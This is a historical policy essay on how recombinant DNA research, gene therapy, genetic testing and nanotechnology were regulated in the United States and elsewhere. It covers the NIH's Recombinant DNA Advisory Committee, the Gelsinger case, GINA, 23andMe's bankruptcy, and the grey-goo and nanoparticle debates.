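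The NIH made a more practical mistake when it promised to revise the guidelines often but set no procedure for doing so. Within six months, the guidelines clearly needed revision. Opponents could challenge any change by objecting to how the NIH had made it, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years while the research moved on.

### Cambridge and Congress

At first the guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, but other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. Private companies could ignore them. Some people wanted Congress to close this gap, while others wanted their own city to decide.

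In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It appointed a board to study the question, whose members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additional restrictions, and the council agreed.

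So a group of outsiders with time to listen reached nearly the same answer as the NIH's experts. Their decision may even have helped industry. Scheffler (2025) argues that the local disputes around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology to operate there.

None of the federal bills reached the floor of either house. Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977, while Fredrickson counts 12 in that Congress as a whole. Many scientists were indifferent until February 1977, when the NIH invited leading researchers to hear extracts from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. Scientists and their organisations then lobbied hard against the bills. Supporters of regulation also disagreed among themselves, particularly over whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules.

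By then Berg, who had done more than anyone to start the public discussion, regretted how it had turned out. He called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator, quoted in Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine.

### Why did the NIH relax the rules?

In June 1977 the NIH brought together specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about *E. coli*. They agreed that the K-12 strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Much of the evidence was old. According to Fredrickson, the plasmid panel at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but the debate had moved too fast for anyone to absorb them. One change was that the NIH was now asking people who studied infections.

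The revised guidelines, issued in December 1978, lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. They also added the missing procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change, the NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, and the committee would discuss it in public and vote. The NIH then changed the rules about every three months. The revision also gave critics a larger role. The RAC had begun with 14 scientists and now had 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Every local biosafety committee had to include two people from outside its institution.

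Meanwhile, two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, were testing the danger directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. If the mice became infected, then bacteria could deliver a dangerous virus in a new way. Caution about recombinant DNA made its risks harder to measure, because opponents sued to stop the experiment and a court ruled for the NIH only in March 1978.

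The bacteria did not infect the mice, and at a press conference in 1979 the NIH presented the work as showing that this kind of research was safe. The historian Susan Wright later found a transcript of the 1976 meeting at which virologists had planned the test. According to the environmental magazine Grist, they discussed using a hardier bacterium, which one of them thought made more scientific sense, but worried about the political effect. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one participant said. Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours and that this result never appeared in a major journal. The article is polemical and gives Wright's findings second-hand, so its claim about the tumours is weaker evidence than the quotations from the meeting.

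It was sensible to test weakened K-12, since laboratories were supposed to use it. But Berg's committee had also worried that *E. coli* might pass new genes to other bacteria in the gut, and a test with a weakened strain could reveal little about what would happen if it did. The results also came too late to explain the 1978 revision, though they could support the further relaxations that followed.

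Commercial prospects had improved greatly in the same period. Researchers used bacteria to make the hormone somatostatin in 1977 and human insulin in 1978. Critics noticed investors' growing interest. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the radical magazine Science for the People, described biologists briefing Wall Street. Wright's *Molecular Politics*, which compares American and British policy, explains the rules as the result of a contest among corporations, scientists and other groups for control of a technology that promised to remake the living world. On this view, the scientists' risk assessments were part of the contest and gave the NIH grounds for a decision that powerful groups already wanted.

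Some facts support this explanation. The NIH met pharmaceutical companies to discuss their problems with the proposed revision, and the virologists' remarks show that at least one safety test was designed with public reaction in mind. But the guidelines did not bind companies, so lower containment levels gave them little direct relief. Environmental groups also met the NIH, and won seats for people outside science. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, possibly because their experts had read the same evidence, or because no country wanted to lose an industry to its rivals.

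The evidence about K-12 is probably enough to explain why the NIH lowered containment for experiments with it. Pressure does more to explain how the virologists designed the polyoma test and why Congress never extended the rules to companies. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary reporting scheme, inviting companies to register their experiments and submit safety information to the RAC. Genentech and Eli Lilly were among those that took part.

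Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the RAC had delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thought the delay was justified because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger. Having served on the committee, Walters was not a neutral judge of its record, but his low estimate fits how quickly the industry grew.

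### Gene therapy and its promises

In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers proposed abolishing the RAC and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson preferred to loosen the rules and keep the committee. Keeping it mattered because doctors were starting to put recombinant DNA into people.

Gene therapy treats disease by giving a patient genetic material, often carried into the cells by an altered virus called a vector. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it without authorisation on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH penalised Cline through his research grants, its main way of enforcing its guidelines. The RAC then took on reviewing proposed trials one by one, and in 1990 NIH researchers carried out the first authorised transfer of genes into patients.

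Enthusiasm grew quickly. By June 1995 the RAC had approved 106 trials and other studies, and 597 people had taken part. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on related research, and companies were spending more. Harold Varmus, then the NIH's director, asked a panel to find out what the research had achieved.

Orkin and Motulsky (1995) reported in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* that no gene therapy study had definitively shown a benefit to patients. Nobody had permanently cured an inherited disease this way even in a mouse. The vectors worked poorly, and only a minority of the studies were likely to produce useful basic knowledge. Yet the public widely believed that gene therapy was already succeeding, which the panel blamed on "overselling" by researchers and their university, corporate and government sponsors.

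This was hype in a strict sense, because the claims went beyond the results already available. The panel thought the hype could hurt patients who never entered a trial. People with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs if they thought a cure was near, and couples at risk of having a child with a deadly disease might count on treatments that did not exist. The panel also warned that companies could use premature trials and uncritical reports to attract investors.

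The NIH had been enthusiastic too. It spent about 5 per cent of its in-house research budget on gene therapy, compared with 1 per cent of its funding for outside researchers. The panel told the heads of the NIH's institutes to stop adding gene therapy programmes just to fill out their portfolios. It still wanted careful human studies to continue, partly because animal studies could not reveal every problem. In trials for cystic fibrosis, for instance, researchers had underestimated how strongly the body would react to vectors made from adenoviruses, a family of viruses that cause colds.

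Companies disliked the report's tone, as Kathryn Brown recorded in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. Some commentators declared the field dead. *Gene therapy: lessons learnt from the past decade*, a review in the medical journal BMJ, agreed that hopes of a quick revolution had been wrong, but called dismissing the field a knee-jerk reaction.

In 1996 Varmus tried to abolish the RAC. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to authorise trials of new medicines, had built up its own expertise in gene therapy, so trials were going through two federal reviews, of which only the RAC's was public. The findings of Orkin and Motulsky's panel could have been a reason for closer supervision, since there is less reason to expose people to a treatment's risks if it is less likely to work. The panel had not formally evaluated the RAC, but it had seen a continuing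 need for experts to review safety. The American Society for Microbiology and others objected to abolition, and the committee survived but lost its power to approve trials.

Three and a half years after the panel reported, Varmus told gene therapists that their field had responded with more basic research and more tempered claims, according to Debbie Strickland's report in the trade publication BioWorld. A volunteer in a gene therapy trial died a few months later.

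### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a genetic disorder that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia properly. He was fairly healthy when he joined a trial led by James Wilson at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers gave him an adenovirus vector, and he died in September 1999. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* (2000) attributes his death to the gene transfer, not his disease.

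Scientists could not immediately explain what had gone wrong in his body. Lisa Seachrist, also of BioWorld, reported that an FDA official had found what the official called "very serious" violations of the trial's approved plan, including delays in reporting. Officials later told a Senate committee that they had relied on the scientists' written reports instead of inspections because they were short of staff, according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy: Senate Hearing Investigates Violations*.

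The NIH then received many reports of other cases. Researchers at institutions with NIH funding were supposed to tell the agency at once about any serious adverse event in a gene therapy trial, meaning a death or serious illness. California Healthline gives the total as 691. The NIH had received only 39 of these reports on time, fewer than 6 per cent, and had not seen the other 652 before.

This number does not mean that gene therapy had killed or injured 691 people. Most of the trials reviewed in 1995 involved cancer, and many seriously ill patients would have died or become worse without gene therapy. Many of the late reports did not explain the cause of death. But more than 4,000 patients had taken part in trials by February 2000, according to Steinbrook, and the NIH could not have noticed a dangerous pattern among them if researchers sent it so few of the cases.

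NIH officials told the senators that they had no explanation, while Walters said that researchers did not take the NIH's rules seriously. Weakening the RAC may have encouraged that attitude, but it had not removed the duty to report. We cannot tell from the figures alone whether reporting was any better before 1996.

The NIH now began to move back towards stricter oversight. An advisory group wanted the RAC to accept trial plans before trials could start, and to formally approve novel methods. Progress Educational Trust's *Regulating gene therapy trials* pointed out that this contradicted the NIH's earlier policy. The FDA and the NIH promised more inspections. A death had led to general support for better reporting, but people still disagreed about exactly what researchers should report. Seachrist reported that when a working group proposed new reporting standards, some of its own members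 and others on the RAC resisted them.

### The end of the RAC

The second relaxation was slower. In 2016 the NIH narrowed the criteria for sending a trial to the RAC, and afterwards found that only 1 per cent of proposals met them. In August 2018 it proposed to end these reviews. Wilson, who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died and by then edited a gene therapy journal, supported the change. Medical Xpress' *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) a good thing?* (2018) summarises his argument that the committee had been essential to the field's development but that this was the right time to end it.

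The change took effect in April 2019. The NIH said it was removing requirements, including those to register gene therapy trials with it and report on them, because other regulators already collected the information (NIH, 2019). That was a reasonable argument if the FDA was doing the job well. The 1 per cent figure was weaker support, because the NIH had written the criteria that excluded the other 99 per cent.

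The NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, and broadened its remit. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics of emerging technologies* (2019) listed gene editing, a set of methods for changing DNA at chosen points, among the subjects the committee might consider. Gene editing was then raising hopes of cures, much as gene therapy had in the early 1990s. The NIH stopped publicly reviewing individual trials while this new group of treatments was on its way to patients. It did not give the hopes for gene editing as its reason, and the timing does not prove that they were.

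Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, treats the change as an abolition rather than a renaming. She found that few people outside American science had noticed, although proposals about the committee had filled hearing rooms in the 1970s.

### Asilomar fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Participants in the original meeting there had been mostly white and male, and none came from China or the poorer countries of the global south. The 2025 meeting included social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and many young researchers.

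Some of those present doubted that the first meeting could be repeated. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Connecticut Public that very few people did this work in 1975, so experts in one room could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale now thinks researchers should not decide alone. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, wanted to discuss safeguards for technologies that "barely exist right now". Adamala had already joined a call for a moratorium on mirror life. These hypothetical organisms, built from mirror images of natural molecules, might escape the immune system.

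Participants in the 1975 conference could vote on an answer to their one main question. Those in 2025 had too many questions for a vote, so they published 27 "entreaties", each endorsed by at least a tenth of them, on subjects from biological weapons to the use of AI in biotechnology. Cobb, who took part, noticed that some difficult subjects had hardly come up, including the genetic modification of human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He concluded that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it much harder to restrain. The secret patent application suggests that the 1975 debate took place only shortly before this happened to genetic engineering.

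The RAC's successor has since closed as well. Its members spent two years planning how to involve communities in research, then presented their plan to Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director. He praised it, but they also learned that the meeting would be their last, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Gene therapy trials in the United States still need clearance from the FDA and from local committees that check each trial's ethics and biosafety. But the NIH no longer has a national committee that could examine a worrying proposal in public before the first patient is treated.

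## Genetic testing: rules for the promised revolution

A genetic test reads a person's DNA without changing it, so most of its dangers come from what people do with the result. A surgeon may remove healthy breasts because someone misjudged a gene variant, or an employer may reject an applicant who seems likely to fall ill. Around 2000, American leaders talked much more about discrimination by employers than about misjudged variants. Congress eventually passed a law against genetic discrimination, while the government spent 25 years arguing over who should check that genetic tests are accurate and useful.

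### What the genome was going to do

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. It began in 1990 and was planned to cost $3 billion and finish in 2005. On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a first draft alongside Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced against it. In the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), Clinton predicted that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Venter saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

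Unlike Clinton, Collins put dates on his predictions. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), he imagined a 23-year-old smoker called John visiting a doctor in 2010. John takes 15 genetic tests and learns that his genes multiply his risk of lung cancer by six, giving him a 40 per cent chance of developing it. The news persuades him to stop smoking. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected predictive tests for many common conditions by 2010. They expected new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020, and thought doctors would probably match each cancer treatment to the mutations in the patient's tumour by then.

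When the first deadline came, Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reviewed an old slide of his predictions and judged that all six had come true, with caveats. But on the slide he had predicted only that tests for a dozen conditions would be available, a lower standard than the one in John's story. Collins admitted in the same article that the ability to make meaningful predictions was "still quite limited", and that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

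Evans, Meslin and colleagues (2011) explained in *Deflating the Genomic Bubble* why the tests helped so little. Most of the gene variants involved in common diseases change a person's risk only slightly. About one American in 1,000 develops Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, so a result that doubles someone's risk raises it to one in 500, and it's hard to see what the patient or doctor should do differently. With very common diseases, everyone is already at high risk and would benefit from the same precautions. Evans and colleagues also noted that using genetic results to motivate people could backfire, because about as many people will learn that their risk is below average as above it, and those with below-average risk may take less care.

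Later research has not supported John's story. Joyner and Paneth (2019) pointed out that nobody had since discovered a gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold. Smoking raises it 20- to 100-fold, which John had apparently ignored. They also cited a combined analysis of 18 studies, which did not support the idea that learning about a genetic risk changes people's behaviour.

The story also went beyond the evidence available in 1999. Collins had to make up some of the genes in John's results, and wrote elsewhere in the lecture that working out the genetics of common diseases remained "a formidable task". The federal government's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention replied that little was being invested in the studies needed to supply the data for such a scenario.

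Researchers on science policy had similar doubts about the wider biotechnology industry. *The myth of the biotech revolution* (Nightingale and Martin, 2004) found that several measures of output had not kept pace with spending on research and development. In 2007, a longer assessment by Hopkins, Martin and colleagues, published under the same title, found that medical biotechnology had been slow to develop significant new products, while governments and others had expected far more. According to a note in the University of Sussex's record of the article, governments were also slow to react to it.

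By the 25th anniversary, genomics had helped some patients a lot, though mostly not people like John. In Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026), the director of a sequencing centre in Barcelona estimates that sequencing finds the gene responsible in about half of rare-disease cases. Many of these patients would once have waited years for a diagnosis. Britain's National Health Service now uses whole-genome sequencing for rare diseases and cancer, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *25 years since the completion of the human genome project*.

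One of Collins's predictions was too cautious. He expected the cost of sequencing a person's genome to fall below $1,000 by 2030, but Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014, as the trade magazine GEN noted in a fairly favourable review of his record. Cheap sequencing did not make the results easy to use, however. The closest thing to John's tests is the polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many variants. *Polygenic risk scores* (Nöthen and Schumacher, 2026) found that its use in clinics "lags conspicuously behind" the research. *The potential of whole genome sequencing in pharmacogenetics* (Gorny, Just and colleagues, 2026) reported that most countries still make limited use of patients' genes when choosing drugs for them.

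Joyner and Paneth went further and found no effect of the project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. That is a fair test of Clinton's promise of a revolution in most diseases, though a hard one to pass for a technology that mainly helps people with rare diseases and some cancers.

### Where the exaggeration began

In 2004, Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta found that most newspaper articles they studied did not exaggerate genetic research, although newspapers are an obvious possible source of inflated expectations. They compared 627 articles from Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia with the 111 scientific papers behind them and rated how far each article exaggerated the research. Progress Educational Trust's *No evidence of media genohype* reports that 63 per cent of the articles made no exaggerated claims, 26 per cent made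 slightly exaggerated ones, and only 11 per cent made moderately to highly exaggerated ones, results that Caulfield called surprising.

Bubela and Caulfield's findings suggest that newspapers were not to blame for most of the hype, but they don't show that most of the articles were free of it. The two researchers judged the articles against the scientific papers, so a reporter who faithfully repeated a scientist's overstatement would have counted as accurate. They also found that 85 per cent of the articles discussed only benefits, and that the papers tended to overemphasise benefits and underplay risks. They suggested that scientists might be subtly hyping their own discoveries, and Caulfield thought scientists were under growing pressure to make their work sound exciting and immediately useful.

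Caulfield also co-wrote *Deflating the Genomic Bubble*, which blames several groups for the hype. Researchers gain funding, jobs and fame from bold claims. Governments often treat medical research mainly as a source of economic growth, and companies have tests to sell. If the overstatement starts in the research paper itself, an official can't detect it by comparing a news story with the paper, so someone has to check the paper's claims against its data.

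### An ethics programme inside the project

The Human Genome Project funded research into its own consequences from the start. Few scientific projects had done anything like it. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI, received 3 to 5 per cent of the budget, which would be $90 million to $150 million of the planned $3 billion. Collins called some of the work the project's "safety goggles".

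ELSI most clearly influenced the debate about discrimination. The project held workshops with a national breast cancer initiative, and the Clinton administration asked Congress for a law against it, largely on the workshops' recommendations. ELSI's working group also assembled a Task Force on Genetic Testing. Collins acknowledged in his 1999 lecture that laboratories might rush tests to market without adequate validation. The health secretary set up an advisory committee to help prevent this, as the task force had recommended.

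Critics charged that ELSI studied distant futures and neglected present problems. This was partly true, because its plan for 1998 to 2003 included the implications of genetics for personal identity and for religious traditions. But the task force was looking at tests that patients could already get. ELSI's more serious weakness was its lack of power. It could fund studies of bad tests but could not take a test off the market, and a committee of the House of Representatives had complained in 1992 that the programme had no proper way to turn its research into policy.

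### A law against a harm that had hardly happened

Promoters of genetic tests expected genes to predict illness, and both the hope for cures and the fear of discrimination depended on that expectation. An insurer has little reason to look at a customer's genes unless they predict illness. At the White House, Venter called for new laws against discrimination to get the full medical benefit of the genome. He mentioned a poll published that morning in which 46 per cent of Americans expected the project's impact to be negative. Collins worried that people would refuse to join studies if they thought they could lose a job or their insurance because of the results.

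There was little evidence that genetic discrimination was happening, though one later case showed that the danger was real. Collins reported in 1999 that nobody had yet brought a claim of it to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on discrimination at work. In 2001 the commission sued a railway company, Burlington Northern Santa Fe, for secretly testing the DNA of workers who had reported wrist injuries, and the company settled.

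Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill against genetic discrimination in 1995, and Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008 with only one vote against it across both houses. GINA forbids health insurers to use genetic information, including family medical history, to refuse cover or set premiums. It also forbids employers with at least 15 workers to use this information in decisions such as hiring and firing. But it does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it does not cover discrimination based on a disease someone already has.

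The first GINA case to go before a jury involved a warehouse company near Atlanta that had tested two workers' DNA to find out who was leaving faeces around the building. Neither man matched, and in 2015 the jury awarded them $2.2 million. Cases about predicted illness have been rare, perhaps because GINA deters employers or because most genetic tests don't predict enough to interest them.

### Who checks the tests?

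The advisory committee on genetic testing reported in July 2000, a few weeks after the White House ceremony. It recommended that the FDA review new genetic tests before laboratories offered them to patients. This raised a legal difficulty because laboratories design and run many genetic tests in-house. The FDA regulates a test kit as a medical device if a manufacturer sells it to laboratories. The agency held that a 1976 law gave it authority over laboratory-developed tests too, but it generally chose not to use that authority.

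Another federal agency inspects the laboratories under a 1988 law. It can check whether a laboratory detects a gene variant reliably, but it does not review whether the variant causes disease. Errors about this can do serious harm. Some variants of the BRCA genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but many are harmless. GEN described a study in which a significant number of patients had both breasts removed after tests found BRCA variants of unknown importance. Their surgeons had apparently overestimated the danger, so a review of the test alone might not have prevented the operations.

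A test can also be accurate but useless. A panel called Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention reviewed the evidence for genetic tests. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Still Waiting for the Genomic Revolution in Medicine*, all but one of its early reviews were neutral or unfavourable, generally because the panel found no evidence of a health benefit.

The FDA was firmer with 23andMe, a company that sold tests directly to the public. Customers mailed in a tube of saliva and received reports that eventually covered more than 250 diseases and conditions. In November 2013, after years of discussions, the FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing the service because the company had not shown that the tests worked. The FDA warned in its letter that a false positive BRCA result could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery.

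23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers and began submitting its tests for review. In 2015 the FDA authorised one that tells healthy people whether they could pass on Bloom syndrome, a rare disorder. In 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten diseases, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's. A BRCA test followed in 2018, but it covered only three of more than 1,000 known harmful variants, and the FDA warned that a negative result did not rule out a raised risk of cancer.

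Laboratory-developed tests stayed largely outside this system. A second advisory committee called for stronger FDA oversight in 2008. The FDA proposed a plan in 2014, published 20 case studies of tests that it thought had harmed or might have harmed patients, and set the plan aside after the 2016 election. Congress considered a bill, the VALID Act, but left it out of its big spending law in December 2022.

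So the FDA tried again without Congress. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in medical device requirements for laboratory-developed tests over four years, with concessions for many tests already in use. Trade and professional associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down because he held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and not a device. The government did not appeal, and in September the FDA restored the old wording of its regulation.

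That decision left oversight in 2026 much as the advisory committee had found it in 2000. A laboratory can offer doctors a complicated genetic test of its own design without first showing the FDA that the result is meaningful, although New York State runs its own reviews. 23andMe, by contrast, had to get the FDA's permission to tell people about three variants.

### Did the promises cause the gap?

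ELSI's task force, two advisory committees and the FDA all asked whether the tests' answers were right, and they kept raising the problem for more than 20 years. So the gap can't be explained by saying that people were too taken with the idea of predicting the future, and too busy arguing about who might misuse the answers, to ask whether they were accurate.

The law explains the FDA's leniency towards laboratory-developed tests better than excitement about the genome does. The leniency goes back to the 1976 law, long before the genome project, so that excitement can't have started it. It also covered tests for infections and other non-genetic conditions. 23andMe's tests were at least as hyped as those of hospital laboratories, but the FDA acted on them because its leniency did not extend to tests sold directly to the public. The European Union heard the same promises about genetics, yet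 in 2017 it adopted a regulation that sets conditions even for tests that hospitals make for their own use.

Lobbying helped keep American law unchanged. Commercial laboratories, pathologists and university hospitals argued that FDA review would be slow and expensive, and would make laboratories stop offering useful tests for rare diseases. They may well be right about some tests. But insurers and business groups also lobbied against GINA, which is probably one reason it took 13 years. So industry opposition alone doesn't explain why GINA passed and the VALID Act did not.

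Expectations do seem to matter here. A ban on discrimination removed a reason to avoid genetic tests, so both people selling the technology and people who feared it could support the ban. Accuracy checks would have cost laboratories money and might have forced some of their tests off the market. In terms of the promise-requirement cycle, promoters needed GINA to deliver on their promise, whereas FDA review looked like an obstacle. High expectations therefore probably do more to explain why Congress passed GINA with so little evidence of discrimination than why it left the tests alone.

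### What happens to the DNA when the company fails?

In 2000, people who worried about genetic privacy mostly feared insurers, employers and governments. They expected genetic information to be valuable and powerful organisations to want it. Few gave much thought to the possibility that a testing company would collect the DNA of millions of people and then run out of money.

An early hint of this came from deCODE, the Icelandic genetics company. Brown quotes a 2002 newspaper comment that the Icelanders who lost money on its shares had given the company their genes as well as their savings. deCODE went bankrupt in 2009 and continued its research under new owners.

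23andMe had the same experience on a much larger scale. Investors valued it at about $6 billion at its peak in 2021, but customers had little reason to buy a second DNA test, and the company's attempts to develop drugs lost money. In 2023 hackers obtained information about 6.9 million of its customers. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million people.

GINA was little help to 23andMe's customers, because it restricts how insurers and employers use genetic information but does not stop a testing company from selling it. The main federal law on medical privacy covers doctors, hospitals and health insurers, but generally not companies that sell tests to consumers. Customers had to rely on state laws and on 23andMe's privacy policy, which allowed the company to transfer their data in a sale or bankruptcy. California's attorney general reminded customers that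 they could have their data deleted, and by June about 1.9 million had asked for deletion.

The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for 23andMe in May. More than two dozen states went to court to prevent a sale of genetic data without each customer's consent. A nonprofit set up by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder, won with a bid of $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale in June, after hearing from an ombudsman appointed to protect customers' privacy. Regeneron had also promised to keep the privacy policy, so the size of the bids largely decided the outcome.

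## Nanotechnology: feared robots, unregulated particles

The word "nanotechnology" has meant two different things. One is a machine that nobody has built, small enough to handle single atoms and able to copy itself. The other is mostly powder, with particles so small that they can behave differently from larger grains of the same material. Manufacturers put it in sunscreen, paint and tyres. In the early 2000s people argued mainly about the machines, although only the powder was on sale.

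The American engineer Eric Drexler described the machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and called them assemblers. They would build products atom by atom, with perfect precision and no pollution. A single assembler could hardly make anything large enough to see, so it would first have to make more assemblers. Drexler supposed that each copy took 1,000 seconds, so the number would double 36 times in ten hours and one assembler would become about 69 billion. By his arithmetic, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This imagined disaster, in which runaway machines turn everything into copies of themselves, is called "grey goo".

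The particles are more ordinary than the robots. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and "nanoscale" usually means between 1 and 100 nanometres. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Small particles have a lot of surface for their weight. Cutting a cube one centimetre wide into cubes ten nanometres wide increases the total surface a million times, from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a material that does nothing as a lump may react as a fine powder. Its appearance can change too. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* (2003) gives the example of titanium dioxide, which makes paint white but leaves no white film on the skin when used as nanoscale particles in sunscreen.

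These useful properties might also make the particles dangerous. A reactive particle could damage cells, and a very small one could pass from the lungs into the blood.

### One word for the promise, the fear and the money

In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research in the field. The government promoted it in language that Drexler might have used. It called one brochure "Shaping the World Atom by Atom". In another document, quoted in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (Sparrow, 2007), it expected nanotechnology to matter at least as much as antibiotics, integrated circuits and artificial polymers combined. By 2002 the United States was spending around $600 million a year on nanotechnology research, and Japan $750 million, according to Ball.

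Drexler's book also prompted fears about nanotechnology. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read it, and in 2000 he warned in Wired magazine that some technologies might be too dangerous to develop. He suggested that scientists consider giving up research on them, possibly including nanotechnology. This was close to what Vinsel later called criti-hype, because Joy accepted Drexler's account of what the machines could do but drew the opposite conclusion.

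By then, researchers working on microscopes, thin coatings and carbon nanotubes (tiny rolls of carbon that are very strong and conduct electricity) were also calling their work nanotechnology. The name helped them raise money, but it also led people to associate their work with Drexler's robots. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry, tried to separate the two. He argued in 2001 that the robots' fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let them go. Drexler replied that the design needed no such fingers, and that living cells already assemble molecules. Though Smalley rejected the robots, his own claims for nanotechnology were nearly as large. He told Congress that it would affect health and wealth as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and artificial polymers combined.

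Congress had to choose between the two meanings when it wrote the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. The House of Representatives wanted a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's kind of production, was technically possible. After nanoscientists protested, the final Act called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a known process in which molecules arrange themselves. The Act also funded research into public attitudes, but as a research law it set no safety rules for particles.

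### How the particles replaced the robots

Arie Rip, who had helped develop the idea of the promise-requirement cycle, traced the change of subject with Marloes van Amerom in a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010). It began in January 2002, when the insurance company Munich Re raised general concerns about nanotechnology and hardly anyone responded. In March, scientists from Rice University in Texas told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that manufactured particles might build up in the human body.

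In July 2002 the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign organisation, asked companies to stop making nanomaterials until scientists knew more about their effects on the environment. In January 2003 it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Promoters of nanotechnology denied that there could be any risk and said that nobody should listen to the group. The group had also listed grey goo among its concerns, which probably made its argument about particles easier to dismiss.

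The robots were still getting more publicity. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about murderous swarms, became a bestseller at the end of 2002. Ball reported in February 2003 that Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had admitted to worrying mainly about grey goo. In April a newspaper reported that Prince Charles was worried about it too. Harry Kroto, who co-discovered the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs, accused the prince of "a complete disconnection from reality". Sainsbury now publicly denied that grey goo was feasible. In June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Rip and van Amerom think that the fuss over the prince contributed to this decision.

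Moderate critics did not get a better hearing at first. A July 2003 report for Greenpeace expressed interest in nanotechnology's possible benefits and did not recommend a moratorium. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an American trade group, still called the report "industrial terrorism".

In early 2004 a toxicologist told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that buckyballs had damaged the brains of fish. Other scientists criticised the methods, but newspapers reported the result widely. In May, Swiss Re published *Nanotechnology*. The company insures other insurers, so it would lose money if people underestimated a danger. It pointed out that some nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres in size and shape. Asbestos fibres harm the lungs because of their form, not because they are poisonous in the usual sense. A British factory inspector had warned about asbestos dust in 1898,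 about a century before the European Union banned the material.

Swiss Re worried about a long delay between exposure and illness. Insurers were already covering products that contained nanoparticles under ordinary policies, and if these products turned out to cause disease decades later, many claims could arrive at once. The company did not claim that nanotubes cause cancer. It noted that nanotubes were only a small part of the nanomaterials then in production, and its table comparing nanotechnology with asbestos listed the risks of nanotechnology as "unknown".

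Rip and van Amerom consider Swiss Re's report the point at which particle risks became a respectable subject. They also argue that it would have had little effect two years earlier, when Munich Re's warning drew little response. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Munich Re had written in general terms while Swiss Re reminded people of a specific disaster. The content of Swiss Re's report may therefore have mattered as much as its timing.

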